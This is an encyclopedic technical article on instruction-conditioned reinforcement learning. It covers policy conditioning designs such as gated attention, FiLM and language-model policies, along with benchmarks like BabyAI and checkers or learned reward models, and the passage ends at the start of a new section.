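# Instruction-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning: Agents Whose Behaviour Is Shaped by Language Instructions

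## What an instruction-conditioned agent is

Instruction-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from reward while a sentence in ordinary language guides what it learns to do. In reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a larger total reward. Getting different behaviour from such an agent normally requires writing a different reward and training again. An instruction is a sentence that comes from outside the agent and states what to do or how to do it. Changing the instruction takes less work than changing the reward, and may change the behaviour too. Researchers have tried this with characters in 3D games, simulated robot arms, programs that click through Windows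 menus, and partners in card games.

### A room with a red ball and a blue box

An agent starts in a room between a red ball and a blue box, three steps from each, with the instruction "go to the red ball". At every step it receives an observation, here the image from its camera, and picks an action, here a step in some direction. Touching the ball earns a reward of 1, touching the box earns −1, and every other step earns 0. The first touch ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. The two objects then change places at random for the next episode.

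The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually a neural network, though a table is enough for small problems. In this room, an agent with an untrained policy wanders, and training shifts nearly all the probability to steps towards the right object.

The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the ball collects its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that sets off the wrong way and turns round needs five steps and gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

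A Q-value is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation. It depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. At the start, a step towards the ball has a Q-value of 0.81 if the agent then keeps walking. A step towards the box has a Q-value of 0.66 if the agent then turns back, and −0.81 if it continues to the box. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate Q-values and choose the action with the highest one. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the action probabilities directly.

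If the instruction changes to "go to the blue box" and the room stays the same, the camera image is identical but the best action is the opposite one. A policy that receives only the observation, written π(a | o), must use the same action probabilities for both instructions. An instruction-conditioned policy, written π(a | o, l), also takes the instruction l as input, so its action probabilities can change with the instruction.

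### The objective

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of language-conditioned robot manipulation, write the ordinary aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Instructions add a second average on top of that one. If s is the state of the world, of which the observation may show only a part, and a is the action, the agent should maximise

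J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, l) + γ r(s₁, a₁, l) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, l) + … ]

where E is the average over the instructions in the training collection, each weighted by how often it comes up, and over the episodes that follow when π(a | o, l) acts under each of them. The instruction appears in two places. Inside the reward, it makes identical movements earn 1 under one sentence and −1 under another. Inside the policy, it lets the agent respond to that difference.

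Suppose the two instructions in the ball room come up equally often. A policy that does not receive the instruction l takes the same paths, with the same probabilities, under both. Any path that returns 0.81 under "red ball" returns −0.81 under "blue box", and a path that touches nothing returns 0 under either, so every such policy averages zero. A larger network or longer training cannot raise this average, because the policy still has no information about which instruction was given. A policy that receives the instruction can reach 0.81.

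That argument depends on how the designer set up the room, and small changes weaken it. If nine instructions in ten name the ball, a policy that always goes to the ball is right 90% of the time and averages about 0.65 without any access to the words. If the named object is always the nearer one in training, a policy that walks to the nearer object earns full reward. A shortcut is a cue like this, which gives the right action in training without the understanding the task was meant to require. If the episode continued after a wrong touch, an agent with memory could also infer the goal from the −1 and walk back to the other object. A high average reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its instruction, unless the training situations prevent an agent that has only the image from working out the goal.

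### Four uses of text

Researchers feed text into reinforcement learning at several points, and they use the phrase "language-conditioned" for more than one of them. A practical way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen in the ball room if someone replaced the sentence after training ended.

The policy π(a | o, l) takes the instruction l as input at run time, so changing the instruction should change the behaviour at once. With the same network, the agent walks to the ball in one episode and to the box in the next.

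An instruction can also be used only during training. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduced InstructRL, in which a language model is given one fixed instruction and supplies action preferences that influence what the agent learns. The policy itself takes in only the history of observations and actions. In the ball-room example, this method would produce an agent that has learned to go to the ball. Giving it a new instruction after training would have no effect, because the network has no input for sentences, so a box-seeking agent would have to be trained separately.

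Other texts describe how the world works without setting a goal. Game manuals are the standard example. A sentence such as "The box is too heavy to push" doesn't change the agent's task, though it may change the route. If the agent receives such a text as input at run time, swapping the text changes the agent's information about its surroundings but not what it is rewarded for.

Finally, a separate program can read the text and use it only to compute reward. Hu and Sadigh describe earlier work by Kwon and Sadigh in which a language model provides the whole learning signal for qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as fairness. An agent trained this way need not receive the text itself. The text affects its behaviour only through the reward, so a new text has no effect until the agent is trained again.

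One system can combine several of these uses. In the ball room, for example, the sentence both fixes the reward and enters the policy. The learning algorithm does not determine how a system uses language. Yao and colleagues, who sort robot systems by the role language plays in them, point out that two agents may both learn by reinforcement while one uses language to shape its reward and the other takes it as a direct input to the policy. Sentences that an agent's own system writes from its experience are rules rather than instructions.

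Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) draw an older, coarser distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*. They call a problem language-conditional when language is part of the task itself, so the agent must deal with it; following instructions is the main case. They call it language-assisted when the agent could solve the task without the text but may learn faster or better with it. In their example, a platform game with ladders and skulls, directions for climbing down and jumping to a rope are language-conditional, while a note that a key opens the door of its own colour is language-assisted. They note that the categories can overlap, since extra text can help an agent learn a task that already has language in it.

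InstructRL fits neither category well. The survey separates tasks in which the agent needs language to earn reward from tasks in which it doesn't. The games Hu and Sadigh study can be won without any instruction, which makes the text look like assistance, but there are many equally good ways to win, and the instruction is there to pick one. The survey has no obvious place for an instruction that changes how the agent earns reward while leaving the attainable reward roughly the same.

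### Early systems

Programs that carry out typed commands are much older than this field. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from the early 1970s, followed instructions in a simulated physical world, but Winograd had to code the grammar and the meaning of each word by hand. Later researchers wanted the agent to learn grounding, the link between a word and the thing, property or action it names.

Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, made an early and influential attempt to learn it from reward. Their agent read Microsoft troubleshooting articles and tried to carry them out in a copy of Windows 2000 running inside a virtual machine. At each step it chose a command (a left click, a right click, a double click or typing), an object on the screen, and the words of the current sentence that the command was supposed to express. There were about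 27 options per step on average. The policy gave each option a score, a weighted sum of hand-designed features such as how closely a word's spelling matched a button's label, and turned the scores into probabilities:

p(a | s; θ) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(s, a′))

φ(s, a) is the list of features, θ is the list of weights, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The state s contains the document as well as the screen, so this is an instruction-conditioned policy in different notation. During training, the agent worked through a document and received a reward for the whole attempt. It then moved the weights, in proportion to that reward, towards the features of the actions it had chosen and away from the average features of the alternatives. A negative reward moved them the other way. The training objective averaged expected reward over all the documents, which is the second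 average in J(π).

Checking automatically whether the computer problem had been fixed was too hard, so the researchers used a rough substitute and checked whether at least one word of each sentence matched something on the screen. If a sentence had no match, an earlier step had presumably gone wrong, and the attempt scored −1. Otherwise the score rose with the share of words the agent had tied to commands and fell with the number of commands. On 40 test articles, the agent got 64.7% of individual actions and 37.5% of whole articles right. The same model trained on hand-annotated action sequences got 75.6% and 52.5%, and a baseline that left-clicked whatever the text mentioned got 28.7% and 10.0%. The gap between the agent and the model trained on annotations is smaller than one might expect, given how loosely the reward tracked success.

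Branavan and colleagues' second test gives weaker evidence that the agent was following instructions. It used online tutorials for Crossblock, a puzzle in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through groups of squares. The agent trained on reward carried out 45.3% of the test tutorials correctly, but a version trained without access to the text still solved 34% of the puzzles. Every Crossblock puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid, so an agent can make progress from the grid alone. In the 2019 survey's terms, the Windows articles were a language-conditional problem and the puzzles were a language-assisted one.

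In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) ruled out that escape. They put an agent in a room much like the one with the ball and the box, equally far from two objects, and gave it a one-word instruction that fitted only one of them. The agent earned 1 for picking the right object and −1 for the wrong one, and the episode stopped after 300 steps if it had picked neither. The 59 instruction words covered shapes, colours, surface patterns, relative sizes and relative shades. The agent had only pixels, the word and the reward, without a dictionary or a list of objects.

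With reward alone, the agent learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. Rewards came too rarely to teach it how to see, move and read all at once. It began to learn when the researchers gave the network extra prediction tasks that supplied feedback at every step. One was to predict the next camera image from the current image and the action. Another was to predict the words of the instruction from what the camera showed. The agent that learned fastest combined both tasks with reward prediction and extra practice at estimating future return. In these experiments, reward defined what counted as right but was not enough on its own to teach the words, although summaries of the work tend to credit it with doing so.

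The trained agents could follow some phrases that were not in their training. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on single shape and colour words and about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs, then tested them on the remaining pairs, called held-out instructions. The researchers chose the second object in each test room so that the agent could not succeed by ruling out a familiar pair. Agents that had learned both words usually followed the new combination correctly, even when training had included only two-word phrases. They applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less accurately but clearly above chance.

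A further experiment, by Hermann and colleagues, nearly matches the situation in the argument about the blind policy. They trained one agent on three kinds of task: picking objects of a given colour, picking the object next to another, and picking an object in the room with a given floor colour. The layouts did not reveal which task the agent had to do, so it had to work this out from the instruction. It learned all three, but in the larger two-room layout only after practice in a single room. The learning curves average the best five of sixteen hyperparameter settings (the choices, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training), so they show what the design could achieve rather than how a typical run would perform. The instructions also came from templates with a small vocabulary. Luketina and colleagues found the same limitation in most work up to 2019, partly because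 reinforcement learning needs so many episodes that human-written sentences become expensive.

Later projects used a wider range of worlds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, which aims to follow language instructions in both purpose-built research environments and commercial video games.

### Learning from demonstrations, and two systems called InstructRL

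Much of the best evidence on how policies treat instructions comes from agents that learn without reward. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. For the ball room, someone would steer the agent to the named object a few hundred times and record the images, sentences and moves. Training then reduces the difference between the policy's predicted moves and the person's. The policy can have the same form, π(a | o, l), and can learn the same shortcuts. If the recordings never show the same scene with two different sentences, the policy can often copy the moves well from the images alone. Unlike a reward, which depends on whether the agent went to the right object, the imitation objective depends only on how closely the policy matches the recordings.

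Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Some VLAs represent each movement as a token, much as a language model represents a piece of a word, and newer ones output continuous motions. Yao and colleagues distinguish VLAs from policies that take language as one input among others, because a VLA handles images, words and actions within one shared or closely joined architecture. VLAs usually learn from demonstrations, so findings about them bear directly on how a network uses an instruction but only indirectly on what it learns from reward.

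Two unrelated systems are called InstructRL. *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the name for a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. That policy takes the instruction and images from three cameras as input at run time, and it learns by imitating 100 demonstrations for each of 74 tasks, without any reward. Hu and Sadigh's 2023 method does learn from reward, but its policy never takes the instruction as input. So neither system is a reward-trained π(a | o, l) in the strict sense. From here on, "InstructRL" alone refers to Hu and Sadigh's method, and "the multimodal-transformer InstructRL" refers to the robot-arm policy.

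## How the words reach the policy

A policy network π(a | o, l) has to turn the sentence l into numbers that change how it responds to the image. How it combines the sentence and the image affects which instructions the agent can learn to follow, and how quickly.

### Joining the sentence to the image

A common design starts with a recurrent encoder, a network that takes in a sentence one word at a time. Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. The encoder also keeps a list of numbers called its state. At each word of "go to the red ball", it computes a new state from the old state and that word's embedding. The state after "ball", h(l), has a fixed length and depends on all the words and their order. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is an encoder of this kind that learns how much of the old state to keep at each word.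 Some systems instead use a pretrained text encoder with fixed weights.

A convolutional network processes the image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. After training, one channel may respond to red surfaces and another to blue ones. The simplest way to combine image and sentence is concatenation, in which the network puts all the channel values in one long list x, appends h(l), and passes the result to the next layer. The network has to learn what "red" means from reward. When an action leads to reward, the training algorithm adjusts the weights that produced it, including the word embeddings.

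Concatenation gives the sentence only a limited influence at first. The next layer computes

W₁x + W₂h(l) + b

where W₁ holds the weights on the image, W₂ the weights on the sentence, and b a constant. For any one sentence, W₂h(l) is a constant too. As Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, point out, the sentence therefore only shifts each unit's total up or down. The weights on the image stay the same.

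In the ball room, let r be 1 when the red ball is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The score for turning left should rise with r under "go to the red ball" and fall with r under "go to the blue box". A single layer can't do this, because it computes wr plus a constant that depends on the sentence, and w is the same for both instructions. Further layers can, because the constant can shift a unit above or below the threshold at which it responds. A network that concatenates word and image inputs can therefore represent the right policy, but training has to build the interaction between them out of these shifts, often with very little reward.

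### Gated attention

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, let the instruction multiply the image features instead. Their GRU turns the instruction into 256 numbers. One more layer turns those into 64 weights, one for each channel of the image network, and a sigmoid function squeezes every weight into the range from 0 to 1. The network then multiplies each channel by its weight:

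x′ₖ(i, j) = aₖ(l) · xₖ(i, j)

Here k is the channel number, (i, j) is a position in the image, and aₖ(l) is the weight the instruction gives to channel k. The weight is the same at every position.

Suppose the red ball is on the left and the blue box is on the right. The network has two channels, whose raw values are in the table's top row. The instruction "go to the red ball" weights the red channel by 0.9 and the blue channel by 0.1, and "go to the blue box" swaps these weights.

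| | Red channel (left, right) | Blue channel (left, right) | Sum (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gating | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| "Go to the red ball" | 0.81, 0.09 | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.82, 0.17 |
| "Go to the blue box" | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.72 | 0.18, 0.73 |

A later layer that steers towards the side with the larger sum now sends the agent the right way under both instructions, without any change to the layer's weights.

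Chaplot and colleagues tested the design in a 3D environment built on the game Doom. Each episode contained five objects, only one of which fitted the instruction, and ended when the agent touched any of them or after 30 steps. Agents trained on 55 instructions, such as "Go to the green torch". Another 15 instructions described combinations of attribute and object that never came up in training. In the easy setting, the objects stood in a row in front of the agent. In the medium setting, they stood at random places within view, and in the hard setting the agent might have to turn or walk around to find them. The comparison agent used concatenation, with the same image network, the same GRU and almost the same number of parameters, and both agents learned from reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the right object.

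| Setting | Concatenation, training instructions | Concatenation, held-out | Gated attention, training instructions | Gated attention, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 100 | 81 |
| Medium | 80 | 54 | 89 | 75 |
| Hard | 24 | 12 | 83 | 73 |

The most striking result, the gap between 73% and 12% in the hard setting, is weak evidence of how well the agents handle new instructions. Touching one of the five objects at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the concatenation agent had barely learned the training instructions either. The medium setting gives a better comparison because both agents had learned the task there. On held-out instructions, the concatenation agent's success rate fell by 26 points and the gated agent's by 14. In the easy setting the two designs performed equally well. Each figure is an average over only 100 episodes, so differences of a few points are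 not meaningful. On this evidence, gating mainly makes the link between word and image easier to learn when reward is hard to find, and it also helps somewhat with new combinations.

The 64 weights are also fairly easy to interpret. Chaplot and colleagues found one weight that was high when the instruction named armour, another for skull keys and another for pillars. The generic word "object" had no such weight. Held-out instructions produced similar patterns.

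Gated attention assumes that an instruction is a list of features to look for. Each weight covers the whole image, so the gate can select "red" but not "on the left". The gate also can't combine features on its own. "Red torch" opens both the red and torch channels, so a red keycard and a blue torch still produce some signal, and a later layer has to find where both channels are active. Superlatives fit less well, since whether a torch is the largest object depends on what else is in the room. The 70 instructions included some superlatives, but the success rates pool all types, so they don't show how well the agent handled superlatives.

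### Scaling and shifting

Perez and colleagues' method, feature-wise linear modulation or FiLM, lets the sentence both multiply and add:

x′ₖ = γₖ(l) · xₖ + βₖ(l)

The scale γₖ and the shift βₖ can take any value, positive or negative. Concatenation corresponds to fixing every γ at 1, so that only the shift depends on the sentence. Gated attention corresponds to fixing every β at 0 and keeping γ between 0 and 1. When both are free, the sentence can amplify a channel, reverse its sign, or set a threshold. For example, if γ is 1, β is −0.5 and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, a strong red response of 0.9 becomes 0.4 and a faint one of 0.3 becomes 0.

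In Perez and colleagues' model, a GRU encodes the sentence and sets a scale and a shift for each of 128 channels in each of four successive blocks, or 1,024 numbers in total, however large the image is. They tested the model on CLEVR, a collection of 700,000 questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as how many green objects are the same size as a given block. It answered 97.7% correctly, against 92.6% for people. An earlier model that used separately extracted image and question features got 52.3%, barely more than the 46.8% of a model that received only the question. The models also differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the scales and shifts.

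Answering a question about a still image also involves no reward or exploration, the conditions under which concatenation failed in Doom. Perez and colleagues do cite one use in reinforcement learning, a single Q-learning network that played ten Atari games using a variant of the method. The network was conditioned on which game it was playing, not on a sentence, and the researchers did not study how much the modulation contributed.

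Like gated attention, FiLM treats every position alike, though Perez and colleagues found that the network still relied on the regions around the relevant objects, because those regions contained the features it needed. *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) notes another limit: earlier FiLM models predicted the scales and shifts for every layer from one encoding of the sentence. A single vector suits "go to the red ball" better than a six-step recipe, because it would have to encode all six steps.

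### Processing words and image together

The multimodal-transformer InstructRL processes the words and the image together, without first compressing the sentence. A transformer is a network that takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one using information from all the others. Liu and colleagues cut each camera image into patches and turn the patches and words into tokens in one sequence. The representation of a patch showing a red button can then depend directly on the word "red" and its position in the sentence.

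The encoder was pretrained to predict hidden parts of its input, using millions of captioned images and a large body of plain text. At every layer of the encoder, the system averages the tokens into one vector per camera. A second transformer receives these vectors for the last four time steps, together with the gripper's state and the previous actions. It predicts the gripper's next position and rotation, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. Each predicted action is a key turning point in the movement, and a motion planner fills in the path between these points, so a task usually takes fewer than ten actions.

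This system learns from demonstrations, so its results concern how to feed in language, not how to learn from reward. On ten tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, the model succeeded in 93.8% of episodes when trained with instructions and 59.4% when trained without them. The difference was large for stacking wine (93.2% against 29.5%) and very small for reaching a target (100% against 98.7%), so much of that average comes from tasks in which much of what to do is already clear from the scene.

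One task, pressing coloured buttons in a stated order, is harder because only the instruction gives the order. With ten demonstrations for each variation, the model succeeded 97.8% of the time on instructions from training and 81.5% of the time on instructions with new colours or a new order. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 100% and 88.9%. Liu and colleagues also tried longer instructions that spelled out each movement of the gripper. In that test, success at pressing buttons rose from 52.6% to 63.7%. A comparison model with a separately pretrained text encoder improved less, from 41.3% to 46.1%.

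Liu and colleagues also found that, within their own system, encoding words and images together worked better than encoding them separately and concatenating the results, and better than combining them layer by layer with FiLM. The encoder had been pretrained on captioned images, so this comparison partly measures the benefit of that pretraining. The design also depends on having plenty of demonstrations and on new instructions resembling the benchmark's templates. VLAs take a similar approach but pass the result differently to the part that produces movements.

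### Translating into a task language

People can ask for the same thing in many ways, and a policy trained on raw sentences may treat each wording as a separate task. *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called TALAR. It first develops a compact code for the tasks, then learns to translate sentences into that code, and finally trains a policy that receives the code instead of the sentences.

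The code comes from a cooperative guessing task between two networks. Each training example contains the state of the world before and after a change, and a sentence describing the change, such as "move the red ball to the left of the blue ball". One network receives the two states and produces the code, a string of zeros and ones. The other receives the code and the beginning of the sentence, and predicts the next word. Since the beginning of the sentence often doesn't reveal which ball comes next, the code has to carry that information.

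The string has the form of a logical statement. In 1 100 010, for example, the leading 1 means that some relation holds, 100 picks out the first of three objects, and 010 picks out the second. No one decides in advance which relation the leading digit represents. The translator, which is the pretrained language model BERT with some extra layers, then learns to predict the string from the sentence alone. After that, the translator's weights stay fixed, and the policy learns from reward, taking the observation and the translated string as input.

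Pang and colleagues report success rates 63.2% better than a baseline's in a simulated kitchen and 13.4% better in a task with five movable balls. An earlier version of the work, *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (2023), gives more detailed results for the balls, although it trains the code and the translator somewhat differently. In that version, 13.4 is the difference between TALAR's 99.9% and the 86.5% of a baseline that gives every sentence its own number, both measured on wordings from training. New wordings are a better test of translation, and on those TALAR reached 78.3%, the best policy fed directly with BERT's encoding reached 64.2%, and the numbering baseline reached 47.6%. When the researchers added errors to the training sentences, such as leaving out "the", TALAR still reached 76.3%.

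Most of the benefit seems to come from learning a code tied to changes in the world, rather than from the code's logical form. Pang and colleagues got nearly the same results with a plain binary string as with the logical code, both on new wordings and on sentences with errors. With a plain list of continuous numbers, they got 78.1% on new wordings, almost matching the logical code, but only 66.3% on sentences with errors.

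This approach needs a lot of preparation. To collect their examples, the researchers first trained another policy that could already achieve any of the goals, and the conference version used 50,000 examples for the kitchen and 100,000 for the balls. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset makes the method unsuitable for open-ended settings, where instructions may differ greatly from those in the data. The code is also limited to describing the difference between two states, so it suits instructions about what to achieve. It would lose the part of "move the ball slowly" or "go round the box" that says how to do it, unless that part affected the final state.

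### A language model as the policy

Researchers can use a language model as the policy, instead of translating sentences for a separate policy. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called GLAM, in a text-only grid world. At each step, the model receives a prompt that lists the possible actions, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. Because the instruction is part of the prompt, it needs no separate encoder.

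To choose an action, the system computes how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each action's name. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the model gives "turn" a probability of 0.3, followed by "left" with 0.6 or "right" with 0.3, and gives "go" a probability of 0.1, followed by "forward" with 0.9. The three actions then score 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09. Dividing by their total of 0.36 gives a policy that turns left half the time and picks each of the others a quarter of the time. In general,

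π(a | o, l) = p(a | prompt) / Σ p(a′ | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. GLAM trains this policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy moves in each update. An action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely, and the update changes the weights of the language model itself.

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, on a mixture of tasks such as going to an object, picking one up and unlocking a door. It succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and about 90% after 600,000. A version without pretraining, which chose among numbered outputs instead of action names, was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Training with reward also seemed to work better than imitation on the task of going to an object. The reward-trained model reached 82%, while a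 model trained to copy the same number of steps from a flawless scripted player reached 73%. The second figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the advantage is tentative.

Changing the words after training had very uneven effects. Unfamiliar nouns such as "tree" made no real difference, and made-up names such as "faze dax" reduced success by 13%. Replacing the action names with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", reduced it by 87%, to 12%. With everything in French, the model succeeded at going to an object 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions. Carta and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the action names. The nouns changed from episode to episode during training, but the six action names never did, so the model was never trained to treat them as replaceable. GLAM also assumes that text can describe the situation. It assumes a short list of actions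 too, because each action needs its own pass through the model at every step.

*Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLaRP, which removes both restrictions by no longer scoring action names. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small trained network converts each camera image into a vector the size of a word embedding, so the model can process the instruction and the images that follow it as one long text. Another small network turns the model's output, in a single pass, into probabilities for 70 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or opening the fridge. Reward trains only these two added networks.

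This arrangement preserves what the language model learned from text, but it loses GLAM's head start in choosing actions. The new output network treats "pick up the apple" as one of 70 numbered options and can learn its connection to the word "apple" only from reward. Szot and colleagues compensated by training the agent on 150,000 instructions for a simulated household robot. On 1,000 new tasks in unfamiliar houses, LLaRP succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 25% for a recurrent policy and 22% for language models without any training on the task. The new tasks included indirect requests ("I am hungry for something sweet and healthy"), conditional instructions and requests to move every object of a kind. Pretraining gave a clear advantage, but LLaRP still failed most of the tasks. The simulator carried out each chosen skill by directly updating the scene, so the experiment tested the choice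 of skills but not their physical execution.

Later work still trains language models on reward. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, groups GLAM with TWOSOME and POAD, two 2024 systems that fine-tune larger models in a similar way, and with a method by Zhai and colleagues that fine-tunes a vision-language model. The survey classes LLaRP as a planner instead, which fits its policy of choosing among ready-made skills. In all of these systems, the policy receives the instruction in a form that pretraining has already made useful, but the agent still depends on a reward that distinguishes following the instruction from ignoring it.

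## How the agent is rewarded for doing what it was told

Because the reward r(s, a, l) depends on the instruction, something has to judge whether the agent carried it out. In the ball room, this only requires comparing the object the agent touched with the one the instruction named. Judging is much harder for "tidy the kitchen", and harder still when people can type whatever they like. InstructRL needs no judge because its instruction leaves the game's reward unchanged, but most instruction-conditioned agents do. The judge may be a hand-written program, a trained classifier or a large pretrained model, and the agent learns from the judge's wrong verdicts as readily as from its correct ones.

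### Checkers written by hand

The most dependable judge of whether an agent followed its instruction is a program that can read the full state of the world and only has to handle a language its programmers designed. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a research platform built on this principle. Its world is a flat grid of rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of cells in front of it and receives an instruction such as "put a ball next to the blue door". A small grammar generates 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions from four commands (go to, pick up, open, put next to), descriptions by type, colour and relative position, and connecting words such as "and", "then" and "after you".

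Since the grammar fixes what every sentence means, a program called the verifier can check any of them. An agent told to "go to a red door" succeeds at any red door. "Then" and "after" impose an order on two tasks, while "and" leaves the order free. Instructions leave out the details of execution, so an agent may have to discover for itself that a door is locked and that it needs a key. The reward is 0 unless the agent completes the whole instruction within a step limit, in which case it is

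r = 1 − 0.9 · n / n_max

where n is the number of steps taken and n_max is the limit. With a limit of 100, an agent that finishes in 20 steps earns 0.82 and one that finishes in 80 earns 0.28.

The platform has 19 levels. The first puts a single object in an empty room, so an agent can earn full reward without using the instruction. Later levels add distracting objects, a maze of nine rooms, locked doors and chains of commands, and the last combines everything. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how much training an agent needed to reach 99% success on some of the easier levels, both by reinforcement learning and by imitating a scripted player.

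| Task | Demonstrations, by imitation | Episodes, by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to the red ball, among objects of any colour | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |

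All four tasks take place in a single room. Letting the instruction name the target, instead of always using the red ball, roughly tripled the number of episodes needed. Learning therefore takes many episodes even with an exact checker, because the checker supplies one number only at the end of a successful episode, whereas a demonstration gives the right action at every step. The network's architecture also accounted for some of the training needed. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three minor changes to the architecture and cut the training needed with reward by up to a factor of three. The same changes raised the success rate of imitation learning on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4%.

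Hand-written checkers can also supply the reward when a language model is the agent and its answer is the action. A short program can count the words in an answer, look for a required phrase or test whether the output is valid JSON, a standard data format. Such checks are exact and take little compute, but they cover only part of what the user wants. For example, a hundred words of nonsense would satisfy "answer in a hundred words". A model that learns to pass the checks used in training may have learned only a few formats, rather than how to obey constraints in general. Testing for the general skill requires kinds of constraints that were not used in training.

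### Learning the judge from examples

For some instructions, it is easy to see when the task is done but hard to write a program that checks it. If the instruction is "Build an L-like shape from red blocks", for example, the L may lie anywhere, in any orientation, with blue blocks scattered around it. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to do the checking, using examples of completed tasks. The method, called AGILE, trains this network and the agent's policy at the same time.

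The judge D(l, s) receives an instruction l and a state s, here an image of the grid, and outputs the probability that s satisfies l. Its positive examples come from a fixed collection of instructions, each paired with a correct final state. They don't include the actions that led there. Its negative examples come from the agent, which attempts an instruction while the system stores the states it passes through. The judge then adjusts its weights to reduce

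L = −E[log D(l, s)] over the collected examples − E[log(1 − D(l, s))] over the agent's states

so D rises on the first group and falls on the second. Meanwhile, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step where D exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on that reward. Both then repeat the process with fresh attempts.

As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but the judge is still trained to reject them. The judge becomes less accurate, and the policy gets worse with it. Bahdanau and colleagues address this by ranking the agent's states by the judge's score and discarding the top ones as probable successes. In their main task, discarding the top 75% and using only the rest as negative examples worked best. When they kept more, training started faster but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

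The researchers tested the method in a small grid world where the agent moves coloured blocks. The first task had 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly north of a blue square, written as formal expressions instead of English sentences. The researchers also wrote an exact checker for this task so they could compare the learned reward with the true one. An agent trained on the learned reward succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly, but reached 99.9% when it was also trained to predict rewards, a technique that Hermann and colleagues had used. The main networks were structured to match each expression. A more general design, which processed the expression as a plain sequence, reached 97.5%.

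The agent trained faster with the learned reward than with the true one. Bahdanau and colleagues attribute this to false positives from the reward model early in training. Its false-positive rate was 20–50% in the first 20 million steps, depending on how many states they discarded, and fell as training continued. The agent may therefore have received some reward for near misses before it could complete the task. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

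The judge needed many examples. The agent reached 60% success with 8,000 of them, and the best results took more than 100,000. But the judge remained useful when the world changed. After training, the researchers made red squares impossible to move, and success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the agent further with the judge's weights frozen, and success rose to 69.3%. Only the policy needed to adapt, because the change didn't affect what counts as a red circle north of a blue square.

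The second task, which had no hand-written reward, is closer to the method's purpose. It had 36 instructions for building shapes, with about 390 million correct final states in total. Training used 100,000 examples. People then judged the final states of 200 episodes and found that the agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. Its success rate fell from 92% with four blocks on the grid to 24% with eight, because blocks of the wrong colour got in its way. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, as measured by the learned reward.

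### What a small error rate does

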